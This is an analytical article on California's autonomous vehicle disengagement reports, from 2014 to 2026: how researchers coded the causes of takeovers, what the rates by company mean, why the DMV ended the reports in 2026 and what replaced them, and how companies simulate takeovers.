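Zhang and colleagues wanted to automate the sorting. Three student workers marked which words in a description stated a cause and which stated an effect, then assigned each cause to one of nine categories. For example, they marked "planning discrepancy" as the cause in a sentence about a driver disengagement due to a planning discrepancy. The researchers then trained a language model called ELECTRA on these labels.

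The model scored 0.90 out of 1 at finding causes and effects, on a measure that penalizes both missed words and wrongly marked ones. When it also had to choose the category, the best score was 0.75. These scores measure how well the model reproduced the students' labels, which could themselves be wrong about the vehicles.

Ward used one algorithm to find words that tended to occur together and another to group the 312 descriptions into eight clusters, without setting categories in advance. He then named the clusters by hand. The largest, "safety protocol deviations", covered 3,566 disengagements, or 54% of all those in the 2023 reports. On closer examination, he attributed 1,926 of these, or 29% of the total, to wrong predictions that led to a poor motion plan.

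The clusters seem to reflect writing style as much as causes. The words "pressed" and "pedal" each appear 101 times in two of the clusters and never in the other six, which suggests that the algorithm grouped reports that share a template. In an example Ward gives, his cleaning step removed "Non-inclement" from "Non-inclement weather, dry roads" but kept "weather". He named one cluster for system failures in adverse conditions partly because "weather" was among its common words, so some of its reports may describe good weather.

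### Kinds of failure and how companies describe them

The table below lists the main kinds of failure, each with a line quoted from a report or log. Ward reprints the perception line, and Zhang and colleagues reprint the planning and software lines. The lines on prediction, hardware and other road users come from the 2017 filings, as quoted by The Robot Report. The localization and weather lines are reasons for interrupting a shuttle service, taken from the North Carolina Department of Transportation's *CASSI at UNC Charlotte* (2024).

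| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Line from a report or log | Where else a coder could file it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The system misses, loses or misreads something in the scene | "Root cause: object, lane detection or other issue" (2023) | Control, because the driver had judged the car too close to the lane boundary |
| Prediction | The system misjudges what another road user will do next | "incorrect behavior prediction of other traffic participants" (Waymo, 2017) | Planning or other road users |
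| Planning | The system chooses a bad path or finds none | "Motion planning timed out" (Apple, 2019) | Software, because the program ran out of time |
| Localization | The vehicle loses track of its own position | "GNSS signal loss and troubleshooting" (shuttle, 2023; GNSS is satellite positioning) | Hardware, if the antenna is at fault |
| Hardware | A sensor, computer or actuator fails | "hardware discrepancy" (Waymo, 2017) | Perception, if the part is a sensor |
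| Software | A program crashes or produces invalid output | "Disengage for a software discrepancy" (Waymo, 2017) | Perception, prediction or planning, which all run as software |
| Other road users | Someone else behaves dangerously or unexpectedly | "road user behaving poorly" (Cruise, 2017) | Perception or prediction |
| Weather and road works | Conditions exceed what the system can handle | "Inclement weather" (shuttle, 2023) | Perception, where the Illinois group put rain, glare and undetected construction zones |

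### How the coding decides the answer

In its report for 2017, Waymo used only six kinds of description for 63 disengagements. According to The Robot Report, 19 were due to an "unwanted maneuver" by the car, 16 to a perception discrepancy, 13 to hardware, 9 to software, 5 to a wrong prediction and 1 to a reckless road user.

The most common cause depends on how one groups the causes. Hardware and software, counted together as computing faults, lead with 22 cases if unwanted maneuvers remain separate. Planning leads with 24 if it includes both unwanted maneuvers and wrong predictions. The Illinois scheme would put everything except hardware and software under machine learning and design, which gives 41 cases, or 65%.

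"Unwanted maneuver" is the hardest description to classify because it describes what the car did but not why. A car that brakes for no visible reason might have detected an object that wasn't there, expected a pedestrian to step out, or received a bad command from its planner. Waymo's engineers may have known the cause, but the published phrase doesn't include it.

Researchers can disagree about how to classify a disengagement even when the stated cause is clear. Dixit and colleagues counted reckless drivers under other road users. The Illinois group counted Waymo's entry for a "recklessly behaving road user" as a perception fault, while The Robot Report treated it as the only one of the 63 disengagements that was not a technology failure.

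The same problem arises if a car fails to detect a cyclist and the test driver brakes. The Illinois group would have called this a perception fault, while Dixit and colleagues listed cyclists among other road users. If the report mentioned low sun, a coder using Zhang and colleagues' categories could also choose environment. Each answer can be reasonable, since the driver braked for the cyclist, the sun made detection harder, and the perception system failed. But a study that allows only one cause per disengagement has to leave out the other two.

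Golchin, Grandhi and colleagues (2024), in *UNC Charlotte Autonomous Shuttle Pilot Study*, put very similar events into three categories. They classified a takeover as interaction with other road users if the shuttle treated a nearby vehicle as an obstacle, as an environmental factor if there was an obstacle in the shuttle's path, and as a navigation problem if there was a pedestrian in a "priority zone".

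The choice of categories also explains the sharpest disagreement between the two language-processing studies. Zhang and colleagues had no category for prediction, so it could not appear as a leading cause. Their largest categories were control (2,362 of the 9,511 disengagements in their breakdown) and planning (2,198). Ward found that wrong predictions were the most common specific cause in 2023. These results do not show that cars had become worse at predicting what others would do.

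In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of disengagements to errors in perception, localization and mapping, planning, and control, but their counts for these four categories add up to 65%. The higher figure also includes 989 disengagements categorized as "system general".

The studies agree better on disengagements that the system itself started. Boggs and colleagues attributed these mostly to planning and to hardware or software discrepancies. Zhang and colleagues attributed 44% of them to planning and another 25% to general system faults. Both groups used many of the same reports, so their agreement is only partial confirmation.

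### Drivers' trust and experience

In the same breakdown, test drivers started 82% of the disengagements. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to drivers' discomfort or lack of trust. Ward repeated this explanation, as did the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA in *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*.

The breakdown gives little support to this explanation. Of the 7,761 disengagements that drivers started, the researchers attributed 5,493, or 71%, to the automated driving system and 1,534, or 20%, to the test driver. In most cases, the companies described a technical reason for the driver to step in. They wrote these descriptions afterward, however, so it is unclear whether the reasons were good enough.

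Dixit and colleagues had earlier found that months with more automatic disengagements per mile also had more manual ones, with a correlation of 0.73, and concluded that drivers who see a system fail trust it less. But their data came from only two companies, Google with a low disengagement rate and Mercedes-Benz with a very high one, so the correlation may come from pooling the two companies' data, as in the Illinois study. Drivers also have more good reasons to take over when the software fails often.

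Like Banerjee and colleagues after them, the researchers found that reaction times lengthened slightly as miles accumulated, and they attributed this to trust. The averages by cause are not very informative. Drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to react after system failures and 0.93 seconds in cases involving other road users, but the second figure comes from only 11 cases, and the average for construction zones comes from five. The researchers wrote in their abstract that reaction times differed by type of disengagement and road, but none of these differences in averages was statistically significant.

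A second 2021 paper by Sinha and colleagues, on reports up to 2019, found that automatic disengagements fell with experience while the rate of manual ones stayed high, according to Ward's summary. If experience built trust, manual takeovers should have become rarer too. DEKRA, describing an analysis of the same years, reports a slight increase in manual disengagements. It suggests that confidence in the technology may have stagnated or declined, or that drivers had learned where the system's limits lay, in which case the extra takeovers would be a sign of skill.

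Differences in what companies report could also produce this pattern. California asked companies to report only the manual takeovers that safety required, but one of Uber's entries from 2018 reads "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion". A company that reports such cases will seem to have more distrustful drivers than one that leaves them out.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Boggs and colleagues found that system-initiated disengagements became slightly more likely relative to driver-initiated ones between 2014 and 2018. This conflicts with the finding that automatic disengagements fell while manual ones held steady or rose. Companies entered and left the testing program during these years, and a change in the mix of companies could shift the balance between the two types in either direction.

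Later authors disagree about what Boggs and colleagues found on different types of road. According to the paper's highlights, system-initiated disengagements were more likely on streets and roads. Zhang and colleagues instead report that test drivers were more likely to disengage there, while Ward writes that systems were less likely to disengage there than on freeways. Some of the confusion may come from the word "likely", which could refer to the number of disengagements on a type of road or to the share of those that the system initiated.

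### Takeovers recorded by instruments

Recordings of the vehicle and the road can answer some questions that written descriptions leave open. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presented 16,446 short recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers. Each recording combines road video with data on the car's motion, the driver's actions and the state of the assistance system. The cars had only Level 2 driver assistance, which was exempt from California's disengagement reports.

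In 60% of the recordings, the driver was turning, changing lanes, or stopping for a traffic signal or sign. Such takeovers are weak evidence that the system failed, which supports Waymo's decision to leave routine ones out of its reports. The share could be quite different for test vehicles, which are supposed to handle turns and traffic lights themselves.

Even with video, people disagreed about what had happened: reviewers who relabeled 325 recordings without seeing the original labels chose the same type of situation 79.4% of the time. Written reports are apparently easier to label consistently, since the two researchers who coded California's reports for Sinha and colleagues disagreed on fewer than 2% of entries.

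In the recordings, the driver acted before the system switched off in 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, typically by less than a tenth of a second. In the rest, the system switched off first or at the same moment, but the driver may have pressed a cancel button, so the order of events in a log doesn't prove that the system switched itself off.

Danger can continue after the driver takes control. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. They calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of the cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. California's reaction times ended when the driver took control, so they did not include this period.

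The researchers reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 97 in which the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's data. They could not tell from the recordings which sensor or program caused this, so they did not name one. Companies reporting to California often named a component in two or three words, without publishing any recording that outsiders could check.

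Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, could examine the system in more detail because their car ran Autoware, an open-source driving program. The team, from the Technical University of Munich, drove a converted Volkswagen van over 236 km of city streets, rural roads and highway in September 2025. They recorded the main inputs and outputs of each software module, and an expert reviewed all 30 disengagements.

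The expert attributed 12 of the 30 disengagements to perception, eight to planning, three to hardware and one to localization. In the other six, the van was driving safely and legally, and the driver did not need to intervene. California's reports cannot be used to count needless takeovers in the same way, because that requires checking what the system was doing at the time.

In one case, the perception software lost track of a bus ahead and the planner began to accelerate toward it. Waymo's category "unwanted maneuver" would have described this event accurately but omitted its cause. Even with recordings, the expert still had to use some judgment to assign causes. When a bus hid an oncoming car until it was too late to brake, the expert blamed planning, because the perception software could not have detected the car sooner and the planner had no way to allow for hidden traffic. Another coder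 might have blamed perception or other road users.

The percentages also depend heavily on the route. Six of the eight planning failures happened near its end, where stationary vehicles blocked the lane and the van could not decide whether to go around them. Without those six, planning's share would drop from 27% to 8%. Seegert and colleagues thought their results roughly matched earlier findings, including those in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025), which used California reports from 2019 to 2022. The match is weak evidence, though, because Seegert's study recorded only 30 disengagements on one short route.

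A count of takeovers can miss problems that interrupt service, as a shuttle trial at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte shows. From July to December 2023, a small electric shuttle with an attendant on board carried 565 passengers around the campus. It spent 91% of its time in autonomous mode, according to the North Carolina Department of Transportation. Failed communication with traffic signals was the leading cause of takeovers, but satellite signal loss caused 19 partial suspensions of service, low battery caused 17 and bad weather caused 10. The service lost 110 of its 736 scheduled hours, and a count of takeovers would not have shown how much of this was due to the battery.

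The method of recording may also have affected which cause ranked first here. The public dataset *CASSI at UNC Charlotte Disengagement* combines the operator's general disengagement reports with a separate set of reports on the roadside equipment that communicated with the shuttle, so problems at traffic signals could enter the data through either set. In their analysis, Golchin and colleagues kept disengagements due to signal loss only if they had occurred at intersections, although the shuttle could lose its satellite signal anywhere.

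The people running the trial never found out why the satellite signal kept failing, even after troubleshooting with the manufacturer. The operator suspected interference from students returning to campus in August, while the state and the university suspected the shuttle's own technology. Overgrown vegetation was easier to deal with. On one stretch of the route, Grandhi and colleagues counted 22 disengagements in August due to environmental factors, mainly branches that obstructed the sensors. The campus trimmed the branches that month, and these disengagements became much less common, although the growing season was also ending.

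## Disengagement rates, and why California stopped collecting them

The simplest figure to take from the California reports is the average distance that test cars drove between disengagements. In the first two rounds, it was 210 miles for all companies together. In the last reports, for the year to November 2025, it was about 19,000 miles for Waymo and 61,000 for Zoox, another robotaxi company. The cars very probably improved, but the averages are a poor guide to how much, and a worse one to which company's cars are safest. The DMV stopped collecting the reports in April 2026, and its new measures fix some of their faults but not others.

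### Eleven years of miles and disengagements

| Year to the end of November | Autonomous test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 and 2016 (from September 2014) | 1,116,605 | 5,328 | 210 |
| 2017 | about 500,000 | — | — |
| 2018 | over 2 million | 74,550 | 27 |
| 2019 | about 2.8 million | — | — |
| 2020 | nearly 2 million | — | — |
| 2023 | 9,068,861 | 6,584 | 1,377 |
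| 2024 | 4,498,066 | — | — |
| 2025 | over 9 million | — | — |

The first row is the Illinois group's count, and the 2023 disengagements are Ward's count. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019) gives the miles for 2017 and 2018. A later CollisionWeek article gives the 2020 mileage and the fall of about 800,000 miles from 2019. The 2023 mileage is from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). The DMV announced total miles for 2024 and 2025, but not total disengagements.

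Test mileage halved in 2024 and then recovered. Driverless testing accounted for more than half of the drop, falling from 3.27 million miles to 0.55 million, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Twenty permit holders did not test on public roads that year, and nine companies left the program.

A company that drives very little can greatly change the average number of miles per disengagement. Bosch drove less than 0.2% of the miles in the first two rounds, but without its disengagements the average would have been 342 miles instead of 210.

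The 2018 average of one disengagement every 27 miles is the extreme case. Almost all of that year's disengagements came from companies that did little of the driving. From December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox drove about 4.3 million miles, nearly nine-tenths of all test miles in those two years, and reported 479 disengagements. Even if all 479 had happened in 2018, other companies would have reported more than 99% of that year's 74,550. Apple and Uber are the most likely sources. After Zhang and colleagues excluded very short descriptions and those two companies' repetitive entries, only 14,282 disengagements remained for all the years to 2020.

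Even the 2018 total is uncertain. Boggs and colleagues had 159,840 disengagements in their data up to November 2018, about 154,500 more than the first two rounds contained. Spread over the roughly 2.5 million miles driven in 2017 and 2018, the extra disengagements would average one every 16 miles.

### The last reports by company

In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog published figures for three companies from the DMV's data for the year to November 2025.

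| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These three companies' miles add up to 4.7 million, about half of the DMV's total. Since nearly half of all test miles that year were driverless, the table may cover only testing with a driver.

Nuro drove 3% of the miles in the table but had 56% of the disengagements. The three companies together averaged 10,772 miles per disengagement, and the two besides Nuro averaged 23,507.

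An average of 646 miles between disengagements does not support Consumer Watchdog's headline that Nuro's cars could not go 700 miles without human intervention. If disengagements happened at random at a steady rate, about a third of the stretches between them would be longer than 700 miles. The more interesting figure is the change in Nuro's disengagement rate, which roughly tripled from one every 2,044 miles the year before (103 in 210,544 miles), while Waymo's and Zoox's rates improved.

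Zoox's figure is based on only 20 disengagements, so its underlying average could have been anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. Even the low end is twice Waymo's figure, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in routes, software or what the companies chose to report could explain it.

### Modeling disengagements as recurrent events

A yearly average doesn't show changes within the year. From December 2017, companies reported the date of each disengagement, which only some had done before. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses these dates to track disengagements at Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox over the two years to November 2019.

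In statistics, a recurrent event is something that can happen to the same unit again and again, such as a breakdown in a machine that can be repaired. The researchers used a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, a model in which events occur at random but at a rate that can change over time:

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance car i drove on day t, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the company's underlying rate that day, in disengagements per thousand miles. Their product, λᵢ(t), is the expected number of disengagements for that car that day. If the underlying rate is 0.1 and a car drives 50 miles a day, the model predicts 0.005 disengagements a day, or one every 200 days.

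The model adjusts for each car's mileage, so a month doesn't look worse just because the cars drove more, and cars can join or leave the fleet partway through. The companies reported mileage only by month, so the researchers assumed that each car drove the same distance every day of a month.

They estimated λ₀(t) in two ways. They fitted three standard curves from software engineering, where failures usually become rarer as programmers fix bugs. They also fitted a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to follow the data. If a standard curve went outside the spline's margin of error, it was too simple for that company.

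| Company | Cars | Test miles | Disengagements | Two-year average per 1,000 miles | Estimated rate at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 | about 0.1, then 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 | about 0.2, then 0.05 |
| Pony.ai | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 | about 10, then 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 | about 0.6 throughout |

Cruise's average disengagement rate over the two years was nearly 50% higher than Waymo's, but by the end of the period their rates were about the same. Pony.ai's estimated rate changed even more, falling by a factor of about 100, which its two-year average does not show.

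Pony.ai's starting point is unreliable, though, because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about 10 miles a day, and none of the three standard curves fit its data well. Waymo's decline was also less steady than the two endpoints suggest. The standard curve that best fits its data, calculated from the published estimates, rises slightly for about eight months before it falls, although the estimates are too uncertain to give that rise much weight.

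The researchers also tested whether some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengage than others. They multiplied each car's rate by a random factor with an average of one and checked whether the factor had to vary between cars to fit the data. It did not for any of the four companies. That would be expected if the cars in a fleet ran much the same software. But Waymo had fewer than two disengagements per car and Cruise had about one for every two cars, so the test could have missed moderate differences.

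Hong and colleagues concluded that AVs were becoming more reliable overall. Their method establishes that reported disengagement rates fell at three companies, which the Illinois correlation between rates and miles could not. Their method cannot explain the fall because, as the researchers acknowledged, the data included neither speed nor type of traffic.

Zoox, the only company whose disengagement rate did not fall, later improved the most. Its 2025 rate was about one thirty-sixth of its rate in 2018 and 2019.

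### Why the rates cannot rank companies

Suppose two companies test identical cars on the same streets for 100,000 miles each. Each company's cars get into ten situations in which they will crash unless the driver acts, and many others that look dangerous but that the cars would handle. Company A tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, while Company B tells its drivers to wait until they are sure they must.

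| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers that prevent a crash | 10 | 8 |
| Unneeded takeovers | 190 | 12 |
| Total disengagements | 200 | 20 |
| Miles per disengagement | 500 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 0 | 2 |

Company B's rate is ten times better, although its testing is more dangerous and its cars are no better. If Company A's engineers replayed every takeover in a simulator, as Waymo did, and left out the 190 that proved unnecessary, the company's reported average would rise from 500 miles to 10,000 and overtake Company B's, with no change to the cars or drivers.

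The example also shows a problem with publishing the rate as a score. A company can improve its score more easily by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over than by improving its software. The reports contain no evidence that any company did this, but they could not have revealed it.

Companies also drove in different places. Cruise and Zoox tested mainly in the dense traffic of San Francisco, where there are more pedestrians, double-parked vans and awkward junctions per mile than on suburban roads. Companies reported the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove, so nobody could calculate a separate rate for city streets.

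Companies test to find faults, so a team trying out new software or a new vehicle should expect more disengagements than one repeating a familiar route. Nuro's bad year could mean that its system got worse or that it was testing something harder.

The exemption for deployment also distorted the rates. A company that drove 80,000 miles on easy roads with 4 disengagements and 20,000 miles on hard roads with 16 would average 5,000 miles per disengagement. If it then got a deployment permit for the easy roads, only the hard ones would remain in its report, and the average would drop to 1,250 miles even though the company had made enough progress to open a service. A company could also improve its published rate by moving its hardest testing to another state.

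### The complaints and the case for keeping the reports

Companies objected to the metric for many of these reasons. According to the DMV's summary of their comments on the new rules, they argued that disengagements were the least connected with safety of the measures under discussion, since drivers often switched the system off for routine reasons. The DMV had also warned readers about the metric for years. When it announced the 2020 figures, CollisionWeek reported, the DMV cautioned against using them to compare companies or draw broad conclusions about the technology.

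Journalists were unhappy with the reports too. In early 2020, Hawkins described them in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* as a reminder of how few ways there were to measure the success of autonomous vehicles.

That criticism of the reports is also the main argument for keeping them. They were public, came out every year and named each company. Without them, a company could publish only favorable figures, or none. Consumer Watchdog used the last set to argue that Nuro had done too little testing, with poor results, for Uber to use its technology in a San Francisco robotaxi service. The group had another reason to make this argument, because it was also fighting a ballot measure in which Uber sought to restrict the fees of injured people's lawyers.

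Its comparison of Nuro with Waymo and Zoox is weak for the reasons above, but comparing Nuro's rate with its own rate a year earlier is better, because a company is more likely to keep the same definition from one year to the next than to share one with a competitor. A rate that becomes three times worse in a year gives the public a specific question to ask the company before the service opens, though it does not prove that the cars became more dangerous. Without the reports, few people outside Nuro would have known to ask that question.

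### How California ended the reports

The California DMV originally planned to expand disengagement reporting. It published its proposal on April 25, 2025, took written comments until June 9 and held a hearing in San Francisco the next day. The DMV's *Express Terms*, a draft from January 2026, shows the deleted passages alongside the new wording.

Under the 2025 proposal, companies would have reported monthly instead of yearly. They would have had to include any takeover the test driver thought appropriate, any switch out of autonomous mode to avoid leaving the operational design domain, and any stop the system made because it could not continue. Simulations would no longer have excused a company from reporting. The only exceptions were expected disengagements, either in a planned test or at the geographic edge of the system's domain.

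The entries would also have been far more informative. Companies would have chosen the main cause from a fixed list that separated perception, prediction, planning and localization, and could have added a secondary cause, which would have suited cases like the undetected cyclist in low sun. The fixed list would have spared researchers much of the guesswork in coding free-text descriptions. Companies would have reported the software version, the coordinates and what happened after the takeover.

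The industry opposed the expansion, and the DMV gave way. After two more rounds of comments, in December 2025 and January and February 2026, it adopted rules that require no disengagement reports. They took effect on April 28, 2026, as part of a package that also opened the state to self-driving heavy trucks (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

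In its final statement of reasons, the California DMV wrote that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It said the old rule required companies to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. The actual rule in the California Code of Regulations was narrower, covering only detected failures and disengagements needed for safety.

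The DMV's description fits its abandoned 2025 proposal much better than the rule it was repealing. It also fits some of the data, since companies such as Uber did report precautionary takeovers. The main problem was that each company decided for itself which takeovers were routine and which were necessary. A regulator could have responded by requiring companies to report every takeover, as the DMV first proposed, or by tracking events that leave less room for judgment, as the DMV says its new measures do.

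### What replaced them

The thresholds in the table below come from the draft rules and the statement of reasons. The timetable is in the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry.

| Measure | What a company must report | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A takeover in response to a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, monthly; Level 3 deployment, quarterly |
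| Vehicle immobilizations | A driverless vehicle stuck in an active travel lane until a person at the scene or a remote driver moves it | Driverless testing, monthly; Level 4 and 5 deployment, quarterly |
| Hard braking | A loss of at least 3 m/s (6.7 mph) from braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | All testing, monthly |
| Miles | Distance driven | All testing, monthly; deployment, quarterly |
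| Crashes | Crashes in California that the company must report to NHTSA | All testing and deployment |
| Police notices | An officer's notice of an alleged traffic violation | All testing and deployment, within 72 hours of receipt, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |

**System failures** are the measure closest to the old disengagement report. Companies must report a qualifying failure even if a simulation predicts that it would have been harmless, so they can no longer leave these cases out as Waymo did. They must also classify the cause under categories such as software, hardware, weather, construction or other road users, which is roughly what the motor clubs asked for in 2019.

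A company still has to decide whether there was a malfunction and whether the driver took over because of it. Nissan's frozen software module of January 2016 would clearly count. The Nissan that "didn't see the lead vehicle" is harder to classify. If its software was running normally but failed to recognize a car, companies might disagree about whether that was a malfunction. The definition includes degraded performance, which favors reporting it, but such cases were simpler under the old rule, which covered any takeover that safety required. Perception and planning errors caused most of the disengagements that researchers could trace to a cause, so a narrow reading of the definition would leave out much of what was useful in the old reports.

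The required entry is also less detailed than before. It must include the date, time, coordinates and cause, but not the vehicle's identification number or who started the takeover, both of which were on the old form.

Vehicle immobilization reports are a larger improvement because they cover deployed robotaxis, which the disengagement reports never did, and because passers-by and firefighters can see a car stuck in traffic. Companies have to state how long the car was stuck, how they tried to resolve it, and whether it was on rail tracks, blocking an emergency vehicle or near other stranded cars from the same company.

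San Francisco's transportation agency supported the measure but found gaps in the December 2025 draft (SFMTA, 2025). It objected to the word "active" in "active travel lane" because companies could decide when a lane was active. The January draft kept the word. The agency also noted that the definition had no minimum or maximum time. A car could block a street for 10, 20 or 30 minutes while waiting for advice from a remote assistant, and the company might not count the stop if the car then drove off by itself. San Francisco's emergency crews had waited as long as 90 minutes for companies to send someone to a stranded car.

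The DMV also relied on companies to report whether their cars had interfered with an emergency scene. SFMTA doubted that the companies were good judges of this and suggested that the DMV check the reports for completeness against information from emergency services.

**Hard braking** is the measure that leaves companies the least discretion, because the car's instruments can detect every event that passes the threshold. Companies also have to report what the system was braking for, how far away it was and how fast the gap was closing. Outsiders with access to the data could use it to calculate the time to collision, as Wang and Zhou did for takeovers.

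The numbers are hard to interpret, however. SFMTA noted that a hard stop may be an excellent response to a child running into the road or the result of driving too fast past parked cars. The DMV originally proposed covering all public roads, but added the 35 mph limit to avoid receiving many reports of harmless braking. SFMTA replied that hardly any streets in San Francisco have a limit that high, although the city had seen more automated driving than anywhere else in the state. The rule exempts deployed robotaxis. It also covers only braking by the automated system, so it leaves out hard braking by a test driver who has taken over.

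The state now gets mileage for deployed vehicles as well as test vehicles, so it can calculate immobilization and crash rates per mile. It still does not get mileage by city or road type. SFMTA had asked for a breakdown by county and large city because the same number of immobilizations means something different on downtown streets than on rural roads, but the DMV did not include it.

Companies still write their own crash reports, but they now send the DMV the same ones they file with NHTSA under the Standing General Order, a 2021 federal order that requires them to report crashes involving automated driving. Both agencies therefore use the same definitions, which also cover deployed vehicles. California adopted the June 2025 version of the order and will keep using it even if NHTSA withdraws the order.

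Since July 1, 2026, police officers who see an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer. This is the only measure that starts with someone outside the company. It depends on an officer being there and having time to write the notice. SFMTA warned that the form relied too heavily on a written narrative, which might force officers to return to the station to finish it. SFMTA had also asked the DMV to make companies report tickets from speed cameras, which don't need an officer, but it found no such requirement in the revised draft.

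The new rules also give companies a stronger reason to keep their numbers low. A company that wants to change the conditions of its driverless testing permit, for example to cover new roads, must now report its system failures, crashes and hard braking from the past year. Using safety data in permit decisions is sensible, but a test driver who hesitates to take over could now help the employer get a permit as well as a better score. To guard against this, the DMV can now demand technical records of a system failure, including sensor data from the 30 seconds before it, so it can check an entry even if the public can't.

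### The first months of the new system

Crash reporting under the new rules began at once. Monthly reports started on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. The last disengagement reports covered testing through November 2025, so neither system of regular failure reports covers about eight months of testing. The new counts of system failures also cannot extend the old series, because they leave out many events that companies used to report as disengagements.

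The DMV's strongest action since then, its November 11 order keeping Waymo off the freeways, concerned behavior that the new measures cover poorly. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area on U.S. Route 101, and another had appeared to try to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break. A driverless car can enter a work zone and drive out again without crashing, braking hard or becoming stuck. Unless an officer writes a notice, such an event could be missing from all of the new reports.

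No figures from the new monthly or quarterly reports appear to have been published by early December 2026. In late May, before these reports began, the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing* page offered companies blank templates for them. The sections of the testing rules that created the reports set filing deadlines for companies but no date for the DMV to publish anything. AB 3061, an unsuccessful California bill, would have required the DMV to post every report online in a machine-readable format within 30 days. Until the DMV publishes the data, people outside the companies and the department know less about test failures than they did under the old rule.

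## Simulations of what would have happened without the takeover

A disengagement shows that a person or the software intervened, but not that a crash was about to happen. Companies use counterfactual simulation, which reruns the event without the takeover, to estimate what would have happened. Researchers also cause faults on purpose, mostly in simulators, to find out which ones an automated driving system can handle.

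The published simulations suggest that most takeovers prevented no collision, and that the rest prevented crashes of different kinds from those that actually happened. These results depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. Fault tests do not measure how often faults occur on the road.

### How engineers rerun a takeover

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, described how Waymo reran takeovers from its 2019 test drives:

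1. Engineers load the recording from just before the takeover, including the car's position, speed and acceleration and its sensor data.
2. They leave out the test driver's actions and let the driving software continue. They used the software version that was in the car at the time, because newer versions had already benefited from the same events.
3. The simulator works out how the car would have moved and checks whether it would have overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else. If not, the event counts as a miss.
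4. If there is an overlap, a model of human reactions replaces the other road user's recorded movement. In the model, the person brakes or swerves after a delay, within human limits.
5. If the two still touch, the event counts as a simulated contact. The engineers then estimate the risk of injury from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

The fourth step is necessary because other people on the road responded to what the car really did. Suppose a test car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, and the test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't crossing and takes over to keep up speed. The car behind has no reason to brake. If the simulated car continues to slow, the recorded car behind will drive straight through it, although a real driver would probably have slowed too.

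### Google's 13 simulated contacts

Google's first published simulation results cover the reporting period that ended in November 2015. Robohub's *Google’s detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016) quotes Chris Urmson, the project's head of engineering, on the results. In 13 of 69 takeovers for safety, the car would probably have hit something if the driver had not taken over. Two of the 13 involved traffic cones, and reckless driving by others caused three. In the other 56 cases, the simulated car hit nothing.

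Eight of the simulated contacts came from about 53,000 miles in late 2014 and five from about 370,000 miles in 2015. The average distance between them rose from about 6,600 miles to 74,000, which is too large a change to be due to chance, although the cars may also have driven on different roads. Takeovers for safety became more frequent over the same period, with 29 of the 69 in the last five months, and the takeover rate alone would have suggested that the cars were getting worse. But Google reported no simulated contacts from April to November 2015, so apparently none of those 29 takeovers prevented a collision.

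The early comparison with human drivers counted only actual crashes, so it left out the simulated contacts. According to the simulations, Google's cars would have had another 13.5 contacts per million miles in 2015 without their test drivers, about two-thirds of the Virginia Tech study's human rate of 20.2 crashes per million miles. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some of the simulated contacts may have been with traffic cones, but they suggest that these cars were less safe without their test drivers than the crash count implied.

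### Waymo's 47 contacts in Phoenix

Schwall and colleagues applied the method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo drove with test drivers in 2019, in suburbs of Phoenix with speed limits up to 45 mph. They added 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. They counted every contact, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts, and another 27 takeovers ended in a contact only in simulation. In two of the real contacts, the simulation predicted a somewhat worse impact if the driver had not taken over, so the researchers counted these as simulated. They rated severity on a scale from an international standard, ISO 26262:

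| Severity | Real contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| S0: no injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| S1: at least a 10% chance of an injury, no airbag deployment | 1 | 8 |
| S1, with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| S2 and S3: more serious injuries | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

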